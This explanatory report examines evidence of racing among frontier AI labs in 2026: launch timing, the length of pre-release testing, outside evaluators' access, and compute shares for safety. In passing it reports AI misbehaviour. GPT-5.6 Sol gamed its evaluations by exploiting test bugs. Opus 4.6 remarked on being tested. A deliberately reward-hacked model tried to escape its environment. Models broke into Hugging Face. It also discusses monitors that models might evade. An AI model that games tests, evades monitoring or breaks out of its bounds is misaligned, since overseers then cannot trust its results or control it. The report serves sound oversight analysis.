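Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, February 5, 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) covered both launches that day, and the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) notes that they came within minutes of each other.

The short gap between the launches is more suspicious than the shared date. If each company were equally likely to launch at any time in an eight-hour working day, two launches on the same day would come within 15 minutes of each other about 6% of the time. The probability is much higher if both prefer the same hour. Still, the company that launched second can't have built or tested anything in those minutes. At most, it decided then to release a model it had already finished. OpenAI also had its own reason to launch a coding model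 around then, because it was running a Super Bowl advertisement for its Codex app.

July's cluster involved more companies, but US government decisions did more than competition to bring the dates together. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, xAI launched Grok 4.5 and Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1 in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. A government review had delayed GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reports that the Department of Commerce approved the launch after further tests, and that OpenAI openly criticized the wait. The government had also just lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, which Anthropic restored on July 1.

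xAI and Meta may have timed their launches to OpenAI's, but several launches in one week is weak evidence of that. If five labs each had 12 independent launches a year, at least three of them would launch in the same week about three times a year by chance. The number would be lower if some labs launched less often.

Planned events can explain other matches. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, the day after Sonnet 5.5 came out, but Sonnet 5.5 is unlikely to have determined the date. OpenAI's notes for that day also list more than a dozen other products and changes, including a new subscription plan and always-on agents, and a company needs time to coordinate a launch that large. If Anthropic knew about OpenAI's plans, it could have been the one reacting, by releasing Sonnet 5.5 the day before OpenAI's launch.

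Shared hardware could have a similar effect. Labs that receive the same generation of chips at about the same time may also finish training at about the same time, even if they aren't watching each other.

Customer demand is harder to separate from rivalry. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) describes coding as one of the most competitive uses of AI and notes that, by some figures, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. A lab that speeds up because its customers are leaving for a competitor is reacting to that competitor, even if its executives talk only about customers.

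### OpenAI's code red

The best-documented case of a lab reacting to a rival is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. The company delayed several other projects and moved people and computing power to improving ChatGPT. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

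The technology site The Verge then reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but was now aiming for December 9, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025), which summarized the report on December 5. OpenAI launched the model on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI disputed the connection. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI said outside customers had been trying the model for several weeks, and Kahn infers from this that it was finished before the memo. Other executives, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), said they had worked on the model for many months and that it was not a response to Gemini 3.

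These accounts can be reconciled, because OpenAI could have had a nearly finished model before Gemini 3 appeared and still have moved its launch forward by a week or two. The Verge also reported that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements (reproduced in techyes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*). Simo's denial concerned one particular week, and she had an obvious reason to make it.

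The episode is good evidence that a competitor influenced OpenAI's timing, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI accepted less safety as a result. aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a copy of a news report, says some employees had reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model. Releasing the model anyway would be close to the definition of racing if they wanted time for better safeguards, but would have little to do with safety if they wanted the model to be better at tasks such as making spreadsheets. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

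OpenAI reacted to Gemini 3 without being in real trouble. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that the launch did less damage than Altman had feared. A lab's response to a rival depends on how far behind it thinks it is, which outsiders usually learn only later, if at all.

### Shorter gaps when a lab is behind

The timing of GPT-5.2 also fits the idea that labs release faster when they fall behind. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI took about three months to release GPT-5.1 and then less than one to release GPT-5.2. The next gaps, up to GPT-5.6's public release, were 56, 28, 49 and 77 days, with no obvious relation to OpenAI's position against its rivals.

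By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for more testing in 2026, even though it seemed to be behind its rivals. That summer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, just below Fable 5's 46.8%. By September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI's releases as slower than its rivals'. Astra arrived 56 days after GPT-5.6.

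The time between two versions is a poor measure of how quickly a lab developed the second. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It almost certainly didn't develop the second model in that week, since it works on several releases at once, as its executives explained when defending GPT-5.2. A short gap may mean that staff hurried, or only that two teams finished at about the same time.

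### The quiet August of 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic launched a major model in August 2026. OpenAI's main new language model that month was a version of GPT-5.6 for approved cybersecurity workers. On August 19, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

The August gap does not stand out in the table, though. The two labs went 39 days without a major launch, from Opus 5 on July 24 to Fable 5.1 on September 1. They had gone 56 days without one the previous winter and 35 days in the spring.

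OpenAI's disclosures are better evidence of restraint. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that on August 18 OpenAI revealed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after a security incident and warned that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay while it was arguably behind its rivals, when restraint is most informative.

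It was also under heavy outside pressure because its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and fifteen state attorneys general had told Altman to preserve all records of the incident. A racing lab might well have slowed down then too. Siegler lists further explanations for the lull, including a White House plan to vet new models, a shortage of computing power, and a wish to control spending before selling shares to the public.

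The end of the lull is ambiguous too. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1, and OpenAI launched Astra that Thursday. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said earlier that week Astra was coming soon, but not whether this was before or after Anthropic's launch. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

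OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organizations and restricted its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. The staged release could have been a precaution, or a way to respond to Anthropic before the model was ready for the public. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what launch date OpenAI had planned before September 1 and whether it changed.

### Always launching second

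A lab might try to avoid driving the race by releasing a model only after a competitor has released a comparable one, so that its own release doesn't raise the public frontier. This resembles the earlier policy that Zarkesh attributes to Anthropic, of staying near the frontier without accelerating it.

A lab that releases a model within days of a rival's launch must have trained the model before the rival launched. It has been developing at about the same speed as the leader, so the order of the launches shows only who announced first. The follower can also speed up the leader, which has to assume that it will lose first place if it delays at all.

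Longer delays don't guarantee caution either. The Center for AI Safety judged Grok 4.5 to be months behind the best models, yet The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that xAI may have broken California's SB 53 by releasing it without the required transparency reports. Siegler notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable letting others lead, but they give up little by saying so, because neither company is at the frontier and both own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

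Releasing after a rival would be better evidence of caution if the lab used the extra time to watch how the rival's model misbehaves in public, check its own finished model for the same faults, and fix them before release. The lab would lose sales by waiting, and it would wait longer when the faults were more serious. A lab that always releases within two days of its rival, whatever users have found wrong with the rival's model, is probably not doing this.

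## How long and how thoroughly does the lab test before release?

A lab can sell its model sooner if it cuts testing short, so a short testing period may be a sign of racing. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, which labs publish with their models to describe how they tested them. Many cards list the outside organizations that tested a model but not how many days they had.

### What the tests cover

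Tests for dangerous capabilities vary widely in cost and speed. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, describes its methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The cheapest tests are question sets that a computer can grade. Others give the model tools and a realistic task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The slowest tests involve human participants. In one study, the odds of writing a workable lab protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using AI models as for those with only the internet.

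Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic ran about 3,200 automated investigations of Claude Opus 5, most of which included many conversations, to see how often it would deceive users, help with fraud or get around a requirement for human approval (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)).

Labs also test their safeguards against misuse, mainly by asking experts to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to help with things it should refuse. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, though one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

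### When does testing start?

The length of testing depends on when you start counting. Counting from the end of training shows how long the lab held the finished model before release. Counting from first internal use includes the time when the model could already cause problems inside the lab. Counting from the day outside testers get access is the easiest to check, because the testers can confirm the date.

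The length of METR's testing of GPT-5 depends on which end date is used and whether weekends count. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 (a saved copy of the model from some point in its development) on July 10, 2025. It sent OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. The time from first access to release was 28 days, or 20 working days, and the time from first access to preliminary results was 22 days, or about 17 working days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, is the source for these dates.

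The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. GPT-5 barely meets that standard on the first count and misses it on the second.

Counting the testing period from first internal use would probably give a longer figure, since OpenAI's staff probably had the model before METR did. Counting from the end of training could give a shorter one, because OpenAI may have kept training GPT-5 after METR received its first checkpoint. Internal use can also begin before a model is finished. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests based partly on coding work that staff did with a "pre-final version" of the model.

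Only tests run before internal use protect against risks inside the lab. OpenAI added such a stage for GPT-6 Astra. A model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before OpenAI made it more widely available internally (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). A lab that tests for two months before release but lets its engineers use the model from the first day protects its customers much more carefully than itself.

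### From months to days

After training GPT-4, OpenAI spent about six months on it before releasing it in March 2023. In August 2022, it began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, but it did not state how long each had access.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week and that one called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, the company's written safety rules.

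The published dates mostly support the Financial Times report. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven days with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. It stopped testing o1-preview three days before the launch, which left OpenAI little time to act on anything METR had found. But METR's later work took longer, with three weeks on o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same month as the Financial Times story, and three weeks on GPT-5.

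GPT-4's six months of testing is a harsh standard for later models. OpenAI now releases a model almost every month, and many are modest updates that don't need that much study. Anthropic says it may skip slow work, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't advance the frontier. Skipping it is reasonable for any single update, but a year of small updates can add up to a large change that nobody has studied at length.

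### Outside testing in 2026

The table covers outside tests of 2026 models when the lab or the tester has published some details of the test. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks. "Yes" in the last column means the lab included the tester's findings in the system card it published at launch.

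| Model | Tester | Access before release | Version tested | Results by release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5) | AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Yes |
| | CAISI | One week | Not stated | Not published |
| | Apollo | First checkpoint 12 days before release; less time for testing | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Published six days after the announcement |
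| GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints, slightly different from the released model | Yes |
| | AISI and CAISI | Not stated | Launch checkpoint, plus one with fewer refusals | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (preview June 26) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, plus a "railfree" version | Published the same day |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 24) | AISI | Not stated | Earlier checkpoints | Yes |

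All of the stated periods are well short of 20 business days. Anthropic's is the shortest, and the company gave AISI less time with Opus 4.6 than the eight days it had allowed for Opus 4.5 the previous November.

Labs choose whether to publish these figures, and a lab that reports three days of testing looks worse than one that publishes nothing, so the figures don't show that Anthropic tests least. miclchen's list has only one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, for which testers had "a number of weeks", and no models from xAI or Meta. A missing figure should slightly lower your confidence in a lab, because a lab with a short testing period has the most to gain by not disclosing it.

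The Mythos row also needs careful reading. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. AISI may have shared its findings with Anthropic well before publishing them, and in any case Anthropic did not make the model public.

A lab's decision to give outside testers access is informative partly because it is voluntary. In August 2026, Britain's AI minister defended the country's voluntary testing system but did not rule out a law requiring testing (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)). If such a law passed, giving AISI access would no longer help distinguish racing labs from cautious ones.

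### Why the number of days can mislead

Automated tests can do a lot in a short time, so a lab that has cut this work from a month to three days may be testing more than before. Human testers would need far longer than a week to hold the conversations in Anthropic's 3,200 investigations of Opus 5.

The amount of computing used in each test can matter as much as how long testing lasts. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that tests with small computing budgets may underestimate what a model can do. When AISI let GPT-5.5 process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt at a simulated network attack, the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Another month of testing at the same limit wouldn't have shown how much better the model could do with more tokens.

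For testing by human experts, hours worked are a better measure than days. Two outside companies tried to break Opus 5's safeguards, one for about 100 hours and the other for about 16. A hundred hours of work would take one person two and a half working weeks, but a team of ten little more than a working day.

Even the results of a long test may not apply to the released model, because labs keep training a model after giving outsiders an early checkpoint, and its behavior can change. Anthropic found Opus 5 less condescending to users than earlier snapshots of it had been. A more serious trait, such as a tendency to deceive, could also change between snapshots. Anthropic tested Opus 5's safeguards on an earlier snapshot and is confident that the results apply to the final model, because its safeguards generally work the same way on every snapshot. That is plausible for filters that sit outside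 the model, but less safe to assume about the model's own behavior.

Letting outsiders test an early version also delays a lab very little, since they can work while training continues. Testing the final version requires the lab to hold back a finished product until the testers are done. A racing lab could therefore give outsiders two months with an early checkpoint without losing any time, but it would find even two weeks with the final version much harder to accept.

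### Saturated tests and Claude Opus 4.6

A test is saturated when a model scores so high that the result can't distinguish it from a more capable one. Labs often use a low score to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once the score is high, the test can no longer show this, however long the lab runs it.

Under its rules at the time, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources, and whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reviews the evidence, quoting heavily from Anthropic's system card.

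The automated biology tests were largely saturated. In a trial with human participants, those who had the model did about twice as well as those who didn't, although experts did not broadly consider any of their plans likely to succeed. Most of the automated tests of research ability were saturated too. In one, the model had to make code for AI chips run faster. It achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup, well past the threshold of 300.

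Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, 11 thought the model probably couldn't replace an entry-level researcher in their field, even after three months of work on the tools around it. Three thought it probably could after that work, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with those five and found that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

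Mowshowitz suspects that the follow-up reminded employees how much depended on their answers. Mowshowitz also considers the question a poor one because it asked whether replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 employees had put the probability at 30%, none would have answered yes, even though a 30% chance is far too high to rule the ability out.

More time to build new tests might have helped, though more time with the saturated ones would not have. Apollo noticed that Opus 4.6's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. Apollo expected that experiments to deal with this would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received its second checkpoint, and within minutes of OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI does not seem to have done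 better, since AISI apparently got just ten hours of manual testing with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Mowshowitz.

Waiting for Apollo would probably have delayed Anthropic's release by several weeks just as its main rival was launching, so not waiting is some evidence of racing. Anthropic also acknowledged being in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", so it can't have thought the question was settled. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it had, and Anthropic may have thought so too, for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. His main complaint is that the process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for a more capable model.

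OpenAI handled a saturated test differently a few months later. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws and also had experts assess the model. It concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which required it to add safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because a working attack on a browser clearly proves a dangerous ability, and nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon.

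A test can also be inconclusive because the model cheats. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sol often exploited bugs in the tests, for example to find the hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

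### A better measure

The total length of testing would be less useful to record than how many days outsiders had with the final version, how deep their access was, and whether anything they found changed the release.

The first figure measures the delay that the lab accepted. No lab or tester has published it for the 2026 models in the table. Labs could easily publish it, since they know when they finished each model and when they gave it to each tester.

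The depth of a test depends on what the testers can see and do. In a shallow test, they can only send the model prompts, with all its safeguards switched on. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had much more access, including to the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's accounts of misconduct during internal use. Even so, METR says that no ordinary test before release could show whether a model is behaving better or just getting better at evading the lab's monitoring. Telling the difference would require deep access to the lab's internal systems, which is one argument for having evaluators work inside the lab.

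Thorough testing also includes letting outside evaluators publish their findings freely. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The best evidence that testing had a purpose is a release that changed because of the results. OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra after its own tests, but it was also under heavy outside pressure at the time, which weakens the evidence. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence still, because OpenAI restricted access at the US government's request (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026).

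Whether outside testing changes a lab's release plans is a useful indicator only over many releases. A single unchanged release doesn't show that the lab ignored its testers, because they may have found nothing serious. But if a lab has released ten models and outside testers have never affected any of them, either the tests are too weak to find problems or the lab isn't acting on the results.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest 2026 case of an outside finding changing a release. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and it reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified. But it made a configuration error in the version it sent back to AISI, so AISI couldn't confirm that the changes had worked. OpenAI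 launched GPT-5.5 without a second check, which would probably have delayed the launch by only days, since the original attack took six hours to develop.

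## How much of its computing power goes to safety?

Compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers and electricity they need. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a frontier lab's compute among serving customers (inference), making models more powerful (capability research), and safety research. Safety research includes alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

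Safety research competes for the same chips as making money and improving the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand for it has historically exceeded supply. Chip time spent on safety research usually can't also serve the other two purposes, so a racing lab will probably be reluctant to give safety a large share. However, it is difficult to find out how large any lab's share is.

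### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. In May 2024, both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%.

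Breaking the promise would be embarrassing for OpenAI, but the wording made a breach hard to prove, so the promise was a weaker signal than it looked. OpenAI gave no schedule, so in May 2024 it still had three years to deliver. It had also promised a fixed amount of compute, which would become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If OpenAI's total compute quadrupled every year, chips that made up 20% of it in 2023 would make up 5% a year later and just over 1% the year after that.

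This history is moderate evidence that safety research lost out on compute at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. It comes mainly from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and it is poor evidence of how OpenAI allocates compute in late 2026. It does show why a promise about compute is worth little without regular figures.

### Anthropic's 6%

About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety research. The company published this figure on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and wants other labs to publish the same measurement. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's reasoning that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

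The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic left two things out of the safety total: work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are smaller models that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. It also points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share understates how much effort goes into safety.

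That last point is fair, but it applies to every lab, so it doesn't explain why one lab's share would be lower than another's.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety uses 6 of a lab's 100 units of R&D compute, and the lab then adds 50 units for a large training run. The safety share falls from 6% to 4%, even though safety researchers have as much compute as before. A figure for a whole year, or one every two weeks, would smooth out such swings and show whether the share drops when a rival catches up.

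Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, which news reports interpret differently. IT之家 and a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute. The first reading is probably right, since two detailed summaries agree on it. If so, safety's share of compute is twice as large in AI-driven R&D as in R&D overall, perhaps because the biggest training runs use huge amounts of compute and few AI agents.

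Anthropic's 6% is far below the 20% OpenAI once promised, but OpenAI's figure was a share of all the compute it had, for one kind of research. Gan also mentions that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wanted at least a third of AI R&D spending to go to safety and ethical use, a target that covers more activities and counts money as well as chips. Neither percentage has the same denominator as Anthropic's, so it is hard to tell from them whether 6% is low.

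Comparing Anthropic with its rivals would be more useful, but Anthropic says that comparisons between labs still need a common method and independent checks. The disclosure is some evidence of openness, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have counted mixed work and classifiers as safety and published a bigger number. Until other labs publish their figures, though, readers can infer little from the 6% about whether Anthropic is racing.

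### Sorting a lab's compute into categories

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a common method that starts with a lab keeping a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the period and who ran the job. For a research job, the lab would also log the code, the datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it would log the model, the amount of text processed, whether any of that text later goes into training, and the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the lab will keep no data.

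Chips differ in power, so the lab would next convert all the hours into a single unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the work into capability research and everything else. The lab would estimate its idle compute separately, including spare machines, downtime, and new racks not yet in use.

Finally, the lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. It would pick these at random, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. A disguised capability project that used a tenth of the compute in that category would be missed in all 30 draws only about 4% of the time. An outside auditor would check the report.

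Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented disclosure for a lab that isn't pacing.

| Use of compute | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | Training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, and internal model use that supports them |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Monitors that check for misuse |
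| Serving customers | 19% | Customer use that doesn't feed into training |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | Customer traffic that the lab trains on, directly or after rewording it |
| Idle | 7% | Compute that is switched off or not in use |

The lab could report four different safety shares from this table. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute and 6% of R&D compute (4 ÷ 68), and the second is the kind of figure Anthropic published. Adding the safeguard classifiers makes safety 8% of all compute. If the lab also left customers and idle chips out of the denominator, it could claim 11% (8 ÷ 72). A lab that published 11% would look nearly three times as committed to safety as one that published 4%, even if both used their chips identically.

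The share for safety research may be even lower than 4%, because that figure covers non-capabilities R&D, which can also include product work that has little effect on what models can do.

The share of compute that goes to capability work may be a better sign of racing than any of these. The lab in the example could double its safety research from 4% to 8% by using some of its idle chips, without slowing work on its next model. In Dean and Larsen's companion example of a lab that is pacing, capability work falls from 66% of compute (the 64% plus the customer use that feeds training) to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. A racing lab would find that change much harder to accept than a small increase in safety research.

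The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also focuses on how much compute labs use for capability research. Its paper *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends such disclosures as the first step towards pacing. The group argues that if a lab delays its training runs but keeps improving its software, the unused improvements accumulate and can cause a burst of progress when training resumes. A delayed run would therefore be better evidence of caution if the lab's compute figures also showed less capability research during the delay.

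Small shares are hard to measure precisely. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of total compute, the error would be small relative to a capability share of 64% but would exceed the entire safety share.

### Work that is hard to classify

Some projects are easy to classify as safety work. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments (sets of training tasks) with flaws that let the model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model became strongly motivated to get high scores and, in simulations, tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The training used compute much as an ordinary run would, but its purpose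 was to understand a danger, and nobody would want to sell the resulting model.

Anthropic's repairs to its real training environments are harder to classify as safety or commercial work. In April, it froze changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its system for reviewing them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, ranging from opportunities to cheat to broken tasks. Fixing an environment makes a model less likely to learn to cheat, which is a safety benefit, but it probably also makes the model better at the task, which is a commercial benefit.

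Dean and Larsen would count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capability research, whatever else it achieves. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also favor a broad definition. They want one under which cutting capability compute slows progress, even if companies relabel projects to get around it, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. Calling everything a lab does "capabilities" would meet all three aims but leave no room for safety research or public access to models. They therefore allow exceptions, and accept that some harmless work will be counted as capabilities because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI.

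Their strict rule, which doesn't count mixed work as safety, suits a limit on capability research, but it gives a low estimate of how much a lab does for safety. Suppose that 10 of the 64 percentage points of compute spent on capability research in the example also made models safer. Safety would be 4% of compute under the strict rule and 14% under a generous one. Anthropic's 6% figure follows the strict rule, and nobody outside the company knows how much mixed work it leaves out.

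The strict rule is harder to exploit, though, which is an advantage when judging labs. A racing lab has a strong incentive to apply the label "safety research" to projects that improve its models, and it may even believe the label is accurate. The strict rule therefore gives a minimum for a lab's safety share that is more trustworthy than the generous rule's estimate.

A lab that races harder runs more AI agents, and monitoring them takes more computing power as they do more work. This could raise the amount of computing power the lab appears to devote to safety. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. Classifiers that check customers' requests also use more computing power as the number of customers grows. They prevent real harm, but any lab that sells a powerful model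 needs them to avoid scandals and lawsuits.

### OpenAI's other 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI announced new monitoring for its riskiest work, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Constantin (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass the increase on to customers.

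This new figure is the extra compute used to monitor current models, and it applies only to the work OpenAI monitors. It isn't comparable to the 2023 promise, which was for research into aligning future models. If a job takes 100 units of compute and its monitor takes 20, the monitor uses a sixth of the combined 120. If such jobs took up a quarter of a lab's compute before monitoring began, the monitors would add about 5% to the lab's total. OpenAI's increase could be higher or lower, depending on how much of its work counts as risky.

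The monitoring overhead is still a sacrifice, because it makes OpenAI's riskiest research more expensive and leaves fewer chips for everything else. But the timing weakens it as evidence of caution. OpenAI accepted the overhead after a public security failure, when a racing lab might also have done so to avoid another. If OpenAI kept the monitoring after attention had moved on and a competitor had pulled ahead, that would be stronger evidence.

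### Shares and totals

A lab's safety share can fall while its safety research grows. Take a lab that has 100 units of compute and gives 8 of them to safety. A year later it has 400 units, and it gives safety 4% of them, or 16 units. The lab can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety compute, and a critic can truthfully reply that it has halved the share. The general rule is

change in safety compute = growth in total compute × change in safety share,

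which here is 4 × ½ = 2.

If the same lab kept capability research at 64% of its computing power throughout, that research would grow from 64 units to 256, a gain of 192. Safety would gain 8 of the 300 units the lab added, or less than 3%. The lab's use of its new chips shows its current priorities better than either safety's share of computing power or safety's total.

In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth in a year. Actual totals for individual labs are mostly estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. Epoch finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, and expects this to continue in 2026. The top labs together probably still used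 less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could keep expanding faster than chip production for a while by taking a larger share of that compute.

There is also a reason to expect research compute in particular to grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

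Labor, whether human or AI, produces ideas and code, and compute runs the experiments that test them. Under this formula, quadrupling compute without adding labor would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra compute becomes more valuable. Tadepalli argues that a lab would then have a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion. The argument is theoretical and isn't based on records of Anthropic's spending.

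If capability teams expand and safety teams don't, safety's share of computing power will drop even if nobody has decided to care less about safety. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a lab has changed its priorities. But a cautious lab should notice the drop and correct it, so a share that keeps falling for a year or two is harder to excuse.

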